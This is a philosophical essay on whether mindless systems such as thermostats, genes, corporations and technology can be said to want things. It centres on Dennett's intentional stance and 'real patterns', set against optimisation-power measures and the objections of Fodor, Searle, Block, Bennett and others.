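# The intentional stance towards mindless systems: Dennett, Deleuze and the wants of technology

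## What it means to say that a mindless system wants something

Engineers often say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees, biologists that a gene wants to be copied, and writers on economic life that technology wants to spread. Most of them would agree that none of these things has a mind.

Philosophers have defended this way of speaking in two different ways. Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind, held that we may ascribe beliefs and wants to a system when doing so predicts behaviour that we would otherwise miss. The French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari held that desire is never a mental state belonging to a subject, so it does not require a mind. Critics object that genes do not acquire wants through natural selection, or products through success in a market. Much of this dispute depends on what "wants" means, because people who use the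 word can be claiming at least four different things.

### Four claims in one verb

Someone who says that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees might mean that it feels something, such as discomfort at 17 degrees that fades as the radiator warms up. That would make the thermostat sentient, meaning that it has the capacity to feel and there is something it is like to be it. Hardly anyone means this about a thermostat, though most people would mean it if they said that a dog at a closed door wants to go out.

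A speaker might instead mean that the thermostat represents a goal, in that some part of it stands for 20 degrees and the device compares the room's temperature with that setting. This is true in a modest way. The position of the dial stands for a temperature, and if someone turns the dial to 22, the room ends up at 22.

The claim that the thermostat behaves as if it had a goal is weaker. If someone opens a window in January, the heating comes on, and it stops once the window is closed and the room is warm again. The claim doesn't depend on how the thermostat works inside. It would also be true of a device with no dial that could only hold a room at 20 degrees.

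Finally, the speaker may mean only that the thermostat or one of its parts has a function, that it is there because of what it does. A doorstop has a function, but it does not behave as if it had a goal, since it stays where it lands if someone kicks it aside. A broken thermostat likewise still has the function of regulating heat, though it no longer does so.

The gene is a different case from the thermostat. Genes have no feelings, and nothing in DNA represents a future in which there are many copies of it. That leaves as-if behaviour and function, and biologists and philosophers disagree about whether those are enough to say that a gene wants something. Technology is a harder case still. Makers give individual tools their functions, but a hammer's function is to drive nails, and nobody designed hammers to spread. So even the most modest reading of "technology wants to spread" needs an argument.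 Kevin Kelly, who calls all technology as a whole the technium, is one of the writers who have offered one.

*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a detailed summary of Dennett's chapter "True Believers", quotes him distinguishing two of these claims. The first is that talk of beliefs and desires picks out an objective pattern in what people do. The second is that a pattern of roughly the same shape in their brains produces the pattern in their behaviour. Both claims are empirical, and someone can accept the first while doubting the second.

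### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett set out his view by comparing three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting what a system will do. For example, someone playing against a chess computer could in principle use any of the three to predict its next move.

From the physical stance, she predicts a system's behaviour from its material make-up and the laws of physics. She would need to know the state of every circuit in the machine and calculate how the currents would flow from there until a move appeared on the screen. Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* tells students that this task would be prodigious but possible in principle.

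From the design stance, she ignores the circuits and assumes that the machine works as its makers designed it. For living things, natural selection takes the place of the makers. Suppose she knows from the documentation that the program examines every line of play four moves deep, scores the final positions and picks the line with the best score. She can then work through the same procedure on paper and arrive at the same move. This method depends on nothing being broken, so she couldn't use it to predict what the computer would do if it were submerged in liquid helium.

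When the chess player takes the intentional stance, she treats the computer as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. She assumes that it wants to win, has correct beliefs about where the pieces are, and will choose a move that makes sense given that desire and those beliefs. If she has left her queen undefended, she expects to lose it. She needs no circuit diagram or documentation, and against a good program this is the only one of Dennett's three stances she could use before her time ran out. But its predictions are less precise, because when several moves are about equally good, she cannot tell which one the computer will play.

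The word "intentional" here refers to what philosophers call intentionality, the property of being about something, which thoughts such as beliefs have and boulders lack. Johnson-Laird warns readers in *Dennett's Ark*, his 1988 review of Dennett's book, not to confuse intentionality with acting on purpose.

Dennett calls anything whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts an intentional system. A good chess computer qualifies, and even a plant does to some extent, because we can predict how it will grow by supposing that it wants as much light as possible and believes that turning its leaves flat towards the sun will get it. The plant doesn't have to "really" believe anything to qualify. Theriault and Young (2014), two psychologists of moral judgement, infer that people can treat a car as having its own agenda while also thinking that real mental states might require a brain.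 Used this way, the stance commits people only to saying that the car behaves as if it had an agenda. Dennett made the much bolder claim that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs.

### Optimisers and how to measure them

A second vocabulary for goal-like behaviour leaves out belief and desire. An optimiser is a process that reliably brings about outcomes ranking high on some measure, whether or not it represents that measure. A chess program is an optimiser, and so is natural selection, which over many generations raises the share of variants that leave more offspring. In the comments on his post *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) said he preferred the phrase "optimization process" to "optimizer", partly because it covers natural selection. He also noted that some feats have no single author, since building a nuclear power plant, for example, requires an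 economy and a history of science.

The definition refers to outcomes and a ranking of them, but not to feeling. An optimiser therefore need not be sentient, although some are, such as a person planning a holiday. In *Nonsentient Optimizers*, a post of 27 December 2008 about artificial intelligence, Yudkowsky argued that creating a new kind of person is a grave moral step, and that developers would avoid many ethical problems if they could build an AI system they knew was not conscious. This proposal makes sense only if a process can steer the world strongly towards some outcomes without being conscious.

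How strongly a process steers is something one can try to put a number on. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, published two months earlier, Yudkowsky proposed to ask how small a target the process has hit. The measure needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a baseline that gives the probability of each outcome if no optimiser were at work. One then adds up the share of outcomes at least as good as the one that occurred, and takes the logarithm:

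optimisation power (in bits) = −log₂ (share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

A process's optimisation power can't be calculated until somebody has ranked its possible outcomes. Suppose a process could end in any of 1,024 equally likely ways, and it ends in the best of them. Only 1 in 1,024 outcomes is at least that good, and since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, the process has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power. If it had reached the second-best outcome, the share would be 2 in 1,024 and the figure 9 bits. If the ranking is reversed, the best outcome becomes the worst, and the same event scores zero because every possible outcome is now at least as good.

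The economist Robin Hanson raised a problem with this dependence in a comment on the earlier post. Without some limit on the preferences we consider, he said, we could explain any behaviour as the optimisation of some preferences. For example, we could explain a random-looking string of thirty coin tosses by supposing that a mind wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky answered that a guess about preferences has to make some future outcomes more surprising than others, and has to improve on simpler descriptions. If a coin always lands heads, "the coin wants to land heads" adds nothing to "the coin always lands heads". On his account, talk of wants is useful where we cannot predict the steps a system will take but can predict where it will end up.

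Shane Legg, an AI researcher, objected that a tiny target in a huge space may be trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, so the target's size alone does not show how capable the searcher is. A reader of the later post objected that a high score need not even be evidence for an optimiser. If we knew that any optimiser in the area would exert at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result would count against there being one, although chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. We therefore have to compare how likely the result is with an optimiser and without one.

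Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimisation by robustness instead of improbability. Under this definition, an optimising system tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a small set of target states, and keeps doing so when disturbed on the way. A ball in a valley qualifies weakly, because it rolls back down when pushed up the slope but stops if it meets a barrier. If a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom is added, the system optimises more robustly because it can cope with barriers too. Billiard balls in motion do not qualify, since nudging one changes where they all come to rest.

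A definition that includes a ball rolling downhill is not a definition of wanting, and Flint did not offer it as one. Two of the further distinctions he drew are useful for the sentences at the start. One is whether a very small change to the system would give it a new target. Changing a few entries in the robot's memory would make it send its ball elsewhere, but no such change would make a ball rolling downhill end up at a different spot in the valley. A tree falls in between, since changing the shape of its leaves would mean altering the genetic code in all its cells at once. By this test the thermostat, with its dial, is more like the robot than the ball rolling downhill. Where such a change is possible, it seems reasonable to suspect that some part of the system represents the goal.

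Flint also asked whether the part of a system that does the optimising can be separated from the part being optimised, as it can with a robot and a vase but not with a tree. He describes a building crew shut in a chamber with bricks, food and a blueprint. If someone knocks down a wall at night, the crew rebuilds it the next day, so the crew and materials together form an optimising system whose target is a finished house. Nobody would conclude from this that the bricks want to become a house. The spread of technology despite obstacles raises the same difficulty, because the system that recovers from those obstacles includes a great many people.

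Neither proposal has settled the question. *Defining optimization*, a research group's account of its own programme, still lists an exact definition among the core problems to solve.

### What people are willing to say about corporations

Philosophers may define wanting so that it doesn't require feeling, but if ordinary speakers don't separate the two, "technology wants to spread" will suggest an inner life whatever its author intends. The psychologists Gray, Gray and Wegner provided some early evidence in 2007 on whether ordinary speakers do. According to Reuter's review of this research, *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, they asked more than 1,200 people to compare pairs of characters, for instance whether a frog or a fetus is more capable of feeling hunger. The answers fell along two dimensions, which the psychologists named experience (hunger, pain, fear) and agency (planning,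 memory, thought).

The philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz turned in 2008 to corporations, which are a good test because people talk about them as agents every day. They looked first at how often certain phrases occur in written English. Phrases of the type "Microsoft intends" or "Microsoft decides" were frequent, while phrases that gave Microsoft feelings did not turn up. They then asked people to rate sentences about an invented company on a scale from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). The means that Reuter reports include these:

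| Sentence about Acme Corporation | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| It intends to release a new product this January | 6.3 |
| It regrets its recent decision | 6.1 |
| It experiences great joy | 3.7 |
| It feels regret | 2.8 |

The list also included a sentence about wanting. Sytsma and Machery, who reprint the sentences in a critical reply, put "wants to change its corporate image" among those without a word for feeling. The means for that group ran from 5.2 to 6.6, compared with 2.1 to 4.7 for the sentences with such a word. The pair about regret is the most informative, since regret is an emotion in both sentences and the word "feels" seems to be what made people reject one of them. But the two sentences also differ in another way, because the one people accepted says what the company regrets and the one they rejected does not.

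Sytsma and Machery object that a corporation differs from a person in how it behaves and functions, as well as in whether it might be conscious. People could be responding to those differences when they deny that it feels joy. In a later experiment from 2010, which Reuter also reviews, the two philosophers described a simple robot that either told colours apart or avoided painful stimuli. On a scale where 7 meant "clearly yes", lay people gave 5.15 to the claim that the robot saw red and 2.54 to the claim that it felt pain. Philosophers usually count both seeing red and feeling pain as conscious experiences, and participants with philosophical training mostly denied that the robot did either. If ordinary speakers distinguish feeling from the rest of the mind, they do so differently from philosophers.

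Another reply is that sentences about what a company wants are about its staff. *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions* notes that if every member of a fraternity gets drunk at its party, people will agree that the fraternity got drunk, and they mean the members. In *Thinking things and feeling things*, Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013) present evidence that people generally understand "Acme wants" in the same way. On their reading, the ratings are little evidence of whether anyone ascribes wants to a mindless thing. There is also some evidence that ascriptions of agency and consciousness are not independent. In the experiments in *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, changing the cues that people use to judge whether a system is an agent, such as whether its behaviour is determined, also changed their willingness to call it conscious.

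The ratings show that English speakers find it natural to say that a company wants something but odd to say that it feels something, so the verb "want" does not always imply feeling. The ratings do not show that people who hear that a gene or a technology wants something will avoid attributing feelings to it. A company also differs from a gene because it has people in it who do want things.

If a want does not require feeling, something else has to justify attributing one to a system. It might be successful prediction, an inner representation of a goal, or, if Deleuze and Guattari are right, an arrangement of things and people to which none of the usual tests for a mind apply. The following sections discuss what is needed to justify the attribution and whether natural selection or a market can supply it.

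## Dennett's case that successful prediction justifies the attribution

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argued that a system really has beliefs and wants if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour "reliably and voluminously". He had already been arguing this for ten years, and admitted he had won few converts.

### How the method works

Chess makes the intentional stance look easy, because the computer's goal and its knowledge of the board are obvious. For other systems, one has to work out which beliefs, and then which desires, the system ought to have given its situation and purpose before predicting what it will do.

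Dennett gives rules for attributing beliefs and desires, so that doing so is more than guesswork. People generally come to know about the things around them. If a man watched a colleague load a gun, we would need an extraordinary story to accept that he didn't know it was loaded. But he probably won't know how many people in the room wear spectacles, because he has no reason to care. Dennett's rule for beliefs is therefore to attribute to a system all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available.

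False beliefs need a special explanation. To settle a bet, a man in a bar once telephoned a biologist Dennett knew and asked whether rabbits are birds. When the biologist said no, the man swore and hung up. It is hard to accept that he really believed rabbits were birds. If he did, Dennett would expect the explanation to consist mostly of true beliefs, for instance that a friend had told him so and that the friend was usually right.

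To attribute desires to a system, we start with basic ones, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and add whatever the system believes will help it satisfy them. Very specific desires usually depend on language. A diner can want a two-egg mushroom omelette with French bread and half a bottle of white Burgundy, but we could hardly attribute that desire to a creature that couldn't ask for it. This suggests that the wants we attribute to anything without language, including a gene, will have to be fairly general.

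The predictions are often coarse too. We can't use the method to predict exactly which shares a trader will buy this afternoon, though it may give us good reason to think she won't buy utilities. In chess, it typically narrows many legal moves to about half a dozen reasonable ones.

Dennett applies the method widely. Trappers use it when they think about what a mammal knows and is trying to avoid. He says that growers in places with late spring storms should plant apple varieties that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come. An electrician told him that lightning wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one, so the way to protect a water pump was to make a better path more obvious to the lightning.

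### The lectern and the Martians

If lightning qualifies, perhaps everything does. Dennett raised this worry about the lectern in the room where he was speaking. If we treat the lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we can predict that it will stay put, and it does.

Dennett disqualifies the lectern because the attribution doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict. We knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose a belief and a desire to fit. Yudkowsky made the same point about the coin that always lands heads. The attribution also fails when we try it on a new case. An agent that wanted above all to stay would resist two porters who came to carry it away, but the lectern won't.

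With people, animals and chess computers, by contrast, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict anything. But this defence seems to make whether something has beliefs depend on who is observing it. An engineer who understands a thermostat completely does not need to talk about what it wants. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who understand us as well as that engineer understands the thermostat. They can predict Wall Street's closing share prices days ahead by calculating the movement of every particle there, without supposing that anyone believes or wants anything. If we count as believers only because the intentional stance is useful, it seems we would not be believers to them.

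Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict exactly how his fingers move as he dials and how his vocal cords vibrate as he speaks. He or another broker could have placed the same order with different movements or words, with just about the same effect on the market. Martians who do not see that all these physically different events amount to the same order miss a real pattern in the world.

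Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling. They both hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her husband says he will be home within the hour and is bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive within the hour and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but he has to calculate every turn and near-collision on the route. The Earthling's ability to predict this from one side of a telephone call would seem like magic to him.

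Dennett noticed a flaw in this story, since a Martian who bets with an Earthling is already treating her as someone with beliefs. He concluded that intelligent beings cannot avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves, or towards others they want to learn from. In his view, anyone is free to take the stance or not, but whether it succeeds is a matter of objective fact.

The Martians could also calculate what would have happened if the broker had used other words, one case at a time, but they would have no reason to group those cases together. So the intentional stance would still be useful even if physical prediction were perfect. Ten years later, Dennett returned to the question of how good such a grouping has to be before it counts as real.

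### Six frames of 900 dots

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) began with a pattern much simpler than a mind, which he called "bar code". He printed six rectangles, or frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Every row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, so that the rows together form five black squares. His program also corrupted some of the dots at random, more in some frames than in others. In frame D the squares are almost perfect. In frames A and C, where the noise rate is 25 per cent, they are ragged but still visible. Nobody can see them in frame F, although the same program produced it.

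To decide whether the pattern is really there, Dennett asks how much information it would take to send a frame to someone else. The sender can always send a bit map, which lists the colour of every dot in order and takes 900 bits. Or she can describe the bar code and list the dots that are exceptions. According to Dennett, the data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". If no such description exists, the data are random, by a definition he takes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin.

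Dennett gives no bit counts for the frames, but we can calculate them for a range of noise rates. Suppose the noise flips each dot with probability p. A receiver who already has the bar code needs to know only which dots are wrong, and the most efficient code for this takes, on average:

bits for the errors = 900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

Information theorists call the expression in square brackets the binary entropy. At a noise rate of 10 per cent, about 90 dots are wrong and 810 are right. Each wrong dot takes log₂(1/0.1), or 3.32 bits, and each right one takes log₂(1/0.9), or 0.152 bits. That makes 299 bits for the wrong dots and 123 for the right ones, or 422 in all.

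| Noise rate | Expected wrong dots | Bits to code the errors | Saving on the 900-bit map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 90 | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 225 | 730 | 170 |
| 33% | 297 | 823 | 77 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 | 0 |

The sender also needs some bits to describe the bar code itself. At 33 per cent noise, the pattern counts as real only if she can describe it in fewer than 77 bits. At 50 per cent there is no saving to offset the description, so the message is slightly longer than the bit map, as Dennett says of frame F.

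The phrase "whether or not anyone can concoct it" means that a pattern's reality depends on the best possible description of the data, not the one somebody happens to be using. Suppose the sender lists the number of each wrong dot. A number between 1 and 900 takes 10 bits, so at 10 per cent noise her list of about 90 exceptions takes 900 bits and saves nothing. The best code would save more than half, so the pattern is still real.

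The philosopher Tyler Millhouse illustrates the same point with image files. The website Geometry Matters reproduces six of his checkerboard images, each with more noise than the last and each 65 KB before compression. After compression, they take up 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB.

### From dots to beliefs

Dennett uses the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, to move from patterns of dots to minds. The game is played on a grid of cells, each either on or off. A cell will be on at the next tick if exactly three of its neighbours are on, will stay as it is if exactly two are on, and will otherwise be off. This rule is the whole physics of the Life world, and anyone who applies it can predict the next state perfectly.

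Some arrangements of cells are nevertheless easier to describe in other terms. A "glider" is a group of five cells that reappears one cell further along the diagonal after four ticks. The cells themselves don't move, but someone who treats the glider as a moving object can predict where it will appear without calculating each cell, provided nothing gets in its way. One could in principle build a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, from gliders and similar parts. It would need about 10¹³ cells and, at a millimetre per cell, a screen three kilometres wide.

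Dennett supposes that such a machine is playing chess against itself. An observer who doesn't know this sees only flickering dots, and to predict what comes next she would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. An observer who guesses that it is playing chess can work out the best move and predict the configuration that stands for it. She will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine, but she saves an enormous amount of calculation. Dennett thinks we save about as much when we predict that someone will duck if we throw a brick at him, instead of tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from there to his muscles.

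Dennett calls the resulting view mild realism. Beliefs and desires are real in roughly the way centres of gravity are. A centre of gravity is only a mathematical point, but physicists take it seriously because it helps them describe real forces. Dennett contrasts this with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless.

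Dennett's realism is mild because it allows two people to find different patterns in the same data and both be right. He imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones calls noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to work much harder for each prediction. Dennett counts both patterns as real if both bettors get rich.

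The same could happen with two interpretations of one person, whom Dennett calls Ella. They might predict her behaviour about equally well over the years and still differ on whether she will kill herself. Dennett holds that there may then be no deeper fact about which of them describes her real beliefs. The philosopher Donald Davidson, whose view is otherwise close to Dennett's, compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the disagreement, because the two scales never lead to different predictions.

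Dennett is firmer with Richard Rorty, who thinks the pattern exists only in the eye of the beholder. Dennett observes that astrologers also see elaborate patterns in human affairs, but that people have got rich only by selling those patterns to others, never by betting on them.

### Objections about what is inside

Mild realism was partly an answer to the charge that Dennett was an instrumentalist, someone who treats the terms of a theory only as tools for making predictions. His earlier writings had invited the charge. *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an early critique that Stich (2011) later reprinted, quotes Dennett calling beliefs and desires "idealized fictions" in a calculus for predicting action.

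Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who defended a much stronger realism about beliefs, complained that instrumentalism avoids the hard question of why, if there are no beliefs, we predict so well by supposing that there are. He proposed that people have brain states that correspond to their beliefs and desires, in an inner code he called the language of thought. On this picture, a clean pattern exists inside the head, as it did inside the program that printed the six frames, and noise partly hides it from anyone watching from outside.

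Dennett answered with more frames, made in the opposite way. He scattered black dots so that they clustered around five positions along the rows, without any edges. Then he ran a simple program that repeatedly picked a column of three neighbouring dots at random and gave all three the colour of the majority. Bars with fairly sharp edges gradually appeared, although these frames had not started as clean bars with noise added. In the same way, many small processes in the brain might together produce behaviour that fits a pattern of beliefs and desires, even if nothing in the brain resembles a list of them. Natural selection can produce such regularities too, since a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without representing them.

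This shows that Fodor's explanation isn't the only possible one, but it doesn't establish a better one. In *True Believers*, Dennett had acknowledged that we do not know how the machinery works, and he expected some version of the language of thought to prove correct, but he could still be sure of the pattern in people's behaviour.

Some readers took Dennett to mean that beliefs have no causal power. He replied with the example of a restaurant that puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and the best way to predict this is to ask how many passers-by will believe there is a free lunch. Changing the colour of the lettering would matter much less. He argues that someone who has found such a predictive pattern has found a cause, because changing what people believe changes what they do.

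Ned Block objects to Dennett's indifference to how a system produces its behaviour. Stich describes two robots that Dennett invented as doubles of a woman called Mary. Ruth has internal processes modelled on Mary's, while Sally runs a quite different program that leads to the same actions. Dennett said that attributing Mary's beliefs and desires to both robots would predict Sally's actions just as well as Ruth's.

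Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that holds typed conversations by looking up its replies in a table. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation of, say, an hour. Whenever the other person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the conversation so far and prints the next line. It would seem as intelligent as its programmers, and we could predict it very well by supposing that it understood what people said to it. But Block concluded that it has no intelligence of its own, because it only looks things up.

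One can reply that nobody could build such a machine. If the other person has only 1,000 sensible things to say at each of 20 turns, the table needs entries for 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, sequences of remarks, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Dennett argues more generally in *True Believers* that small increases in what a system can do tend to multiply its internal complexity, and that the brain must somehow have solved this problem in a finite space. So when we can predict a system from the intentional stance across a wide range of situations, we have good evidence that it contains something much more compact than a table.

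The reply works for any machine we might actually meet, but Block was asking what it is to have a mind. Dennett had claimed that being predictable from the intentional stance is "all there is" to being a believer, so even an impossible machine can be a counterexample. Dennett can either accept that the table has beliefs or add a condition about what goes on inside it.

John Searle distinguished intrinsic intentionality from "as-if" intentionality. A thirsty man wants water whatever anyone else says about him. When we say that a dry lawn is thirsty, we mean only that it behaves in some ways as if it were. If such behaviour were enough for having a mind, Searle argued, we would have to say that water has a mind because it finds the easiest way downhill. Dennett's electrician talked about lightning in much the same way.

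Dennett thought that sorting real believers from as-if ones was an endless task that could be finished only by decree. He illustrated this with a thermostat. At first it has perhaps half a dozen "beliefs", and they are hardly about heat, since the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it differently. Suppose we then give it eyes to see people shivering, ears to hear them say they are cold, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition makes it harder to connect the device to something else and have it still work. Eventually it would be perverse to say that its states were about anything except the temperature of the room. Dennett saw no magic moment in this process when real representation begins.

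The thermostat example supports well the idea that representation comes in degrees. It is a weaker answer to someone who thinks, as Searle did, that real wanting is tied to consciousness, because none of the additions gives any reason to suppose that the thermostat feels cold. But a biologist who says that a gene behaves as if it wanted copies of itself can accept Searle's distinction between real and as-if wanting. Searle objected to the further claim that wanting is nothing more than behaving in this way.

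### Stricter tests

Jonathan Bennett accepted most of Dennett's approach but thought it attributed beliefs and wants to too many systems. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he proposed what he called the unity condition, under which we may explain behaviour by beliefs and wants only when such an explanation unites episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common.

He describes a sea animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus always leads to one kind of movement, so a sentence about the chemical and the tentacles covers everything the animal does, and we don't need to add that it wants food and thinks there is some nearby. Another animal gets its food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. No single stimulus or movement is common to all these episodes, but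 in each one the animal did something that could get it food, or that could have done so in a similar situation. This gives us good reason to mention food in the explanation, and we can predict, for example, that the animal "will go after that rabbit somehow".

A thermostat fails this test. It copes with open windows and cold nights, but always by responding to the temperature at its sensor and closing the same switch. Bennett thinks this is why so many people feel that it is wrong to talk about what a thermostat believes. He grants that the condition is a matter of degree, but points out that some things can still fail to meet it at all. The condition differs from Okasha's unity of purpose, which concerns whether the parts of a system serve a common goal.

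Dennett and Bennett disagree about which alternatives a goal description must improve on. "The thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees" greatly compresses a winter's record of the thermostat switching on and off, so the pattern easily passes the test in *Real Patterns*, which compares a description only with the bit map. But "the switch closes whenever the sensor reads less than 20" compresses the record just as well, and Bennett in effect requires the goal description to improve on this rule too. He observes that Dennett often reasons the same way in practice, since Dennett wrote that finding a "much too simple mechanical explanation" counts against an account in terms of beliefs and desires. Bennett complains only that Dennett never made this a matter of doctrine, which seems fair.

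Millhouse worries about the step before compression. To treat the cells in the Life world as a chess game, someone first has to decide which groups of cells stand for which moves. With enough ingenuity, one can read almost any pattern into almost anything. The Santa Fe Institute's summary of his 2021 paper *Really Real Patterns* gives the example of researchers who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found a signal that seemed to correspond to social thinking. They did this to warn colleagues how easily such results turn up.

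According to the Santa Fe Institute, Millhouse argues that the more complex an interpretation has to be, the less real the pattern is likely to be. He measures complexity by the length of the computer program needed to carry out the interpretation. For the chess player in the Life world, one scheme for translating gliders into moves works for the whole game, so the program can be short. Someone who wanted to read a chess game into the grains of a sand dune would have to redefine the grains at every move, and her program would be at least as long as a record of the game. This test is stricter than Dennett's because it counts the work of interpretation, which Dennett leaves out. Similarly, anyone who says that a technology wants something has to say what would count as getting it, and if she changes her answer for every new case, her interpretation has the same problem as the chess game read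 into the sand.

James Ladyman and Don Ross set a different condition, that a pattern is not real if another real pattern already allows the same predictions more economically. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, objects that this leaves at most one real pattern in any set of data, whereas scientists regularly find several. The sea surface, for example, is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the Earth rotates. It is also about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because mass is unevenly distributed inside the Earth, and about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end, for reasons that include tides, currents and wind. Someone studying one of these patterns treats the others as noise, but oceanographers have good reason to believe in all three.

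### How much prediction, and for whom

No one in this debate has said how much better the predictions must be before talk of wants is justified, and Dennett gives no figure for "reliably and voluminously". His frames suggest that any saving might be enough, but the saving depends on the amount of data. At 45 per cent noise, describing a frame of 900 dots as a bar code saves about 6.5 bits, which is probably less than the number needed to describe the bars. On 90,000 dots it would save about 650 bits. By that standard, the same process would produce a real pattern in the large frame but not in the small one.

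McAllister argues that we cannot determine what exists by setting a conventional limit on noise. He adds that which pattern compresses the data best depends partly on the other causes at work, since different noise can make a different pattern the most economical. He concludes that if any pattern in the data is real, all of them are. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a list of what the world contains, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to describe a particular system in terms of wants. She can ask whether the description helps with that system in those conditions, though she then has to say whom it helps.

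Dennett mentions that a bird tracks insects one at a time while an anteater works through a patch full of ants, so individual insects matter only to the bird. Observers likewise differ in what they can detect and how much they can calculate. A householder who has never looked inside a thermostat predicts its behaviour more easily by thinking about what it wants, whereas the engineer who built it gains nothing from doing so. Yet Dennett thought it would be intolerable if something counted as a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one.

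Dennett could avoid this by comparing the intentional description with the simplest alternative that anyone has found. The householder would then have to accept the engineer's conclusion about the thermostat. People would still have beliefs and desires even if the Martians arrived, because the Martians' calculations are more accurate than ours but far longer. However, a system could lose its wants when someone discovered a simpler description of its behaviour. If a zoologist found that an animal we had thought of as hunting for food was responding to a single chemical, we would have to stop saying that it wanted to eat. Bennett accepts this result. Dennett sometimes seems to, but he never chose a baseline, and any formal measure of predictive gain needs one.

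## Dennett's extension from minds to natural selection

Dennett took the intentional stance towards people and chess computers to predict what they would do next. Biologists often want to know something different. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, and they want to know which of these effects explains why animals have hearts. In an essay first circulated in 1986, Dennett argued that taking the intentional stance towards natural selection helps answer this question too, although natural selection has no mind and plans nothing. He also concluded that our own thoughts get their meaning from this process.

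### A vending machine in Panama

Dennett's main example is the "two-bitser", the part of an American drinks machine that accepts quarters and rejects other objects. Whenever it accepts a coin, it enters a physical state that he labels Q, which we can take to mean "this is a US quarter". A metal slug of the right size and weight also puts the device into Q, and the device responds to it physically just as it does to a coin. We call this a mistake only because the people who built and bought the device wanted it to detect quarters.

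Suppose somebody ships the machine to Panama. It accepts quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 because they match US quarters in weight, thickness, diameter and metal. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise-holder chose the machine because it could detect quarter-balboas, the same physical state now means "this is a quarter-balboa", and a US quarter counts as a slug, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. If the machine reached Panama by accident, the state means nothing when it accepts its first quarter-balboa, but it will acquire a meaning once someone puts the machine to use.

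Fodor thought the example had no bearing on minds. In his view, artefacts have only derived intentionality, meaning their states are about coins or anything else only because of what people use the artefacts for. He held that human thoughts have original intentionality, which doesn't come from anyone else. Searle agreed on this point.

Dennett replied with a story in which you want to see the 25th century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. You can't rely on your descendants to look after you for four hundred years, so you build a giant robot to carry the capsule, find energy and keep out of danger. It may have to compete or form alliances with robots that other people have built for the same purpose. It will need to set itself new goals as circumstances change, and some of these may turn out badly for you. On Fodor's view, the robot would plan and decide only in an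 as-if sense, because all its goals derive from the purpose you built it for.

But the biologist Richard Dawkins described living things in much the same way in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), as survival machines that natural selection has shaped to preserve their genes. If the robot's goals are second-hand because it exists to protect a sleeper, so are ours.

Dennett saw that it seems odd for real wants to come from genes, which are mindless and only behave as if they wanted things. His answer is that genes benefit from the design but natural selection does the designing, and that selection can favour a trait for one reason and not another without representing either reason. An animal with a silent heart would have lived as long as its rivals, but one whose heart thumped without pumping blood would have died. So selection favoured hearts for pumping, and that would be true even if no biologist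 had ever thought about it.

The robot story removes one argument against artefacts having real wants. Anyone who says that a machine has no real wants because its goals came from its makers has to explain why a similar argument doesn't apply to people. But the story gives no positive reason to think that the robot wants anything, and it doesn't answer Searle's objection that real wanting is tied to consciousness.

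The philosopher Fred Dretske looked for a middle position. He suggested that a machine's states could gain their own meaning if the machine learned from experience, so an artefact might acquire original intentionality but could not have it when first switched on. Dennett replied that selection is also trial and error, over many lifetimes instead of one. He saw no reason why selection couldn't give a state its meaning if learning can.

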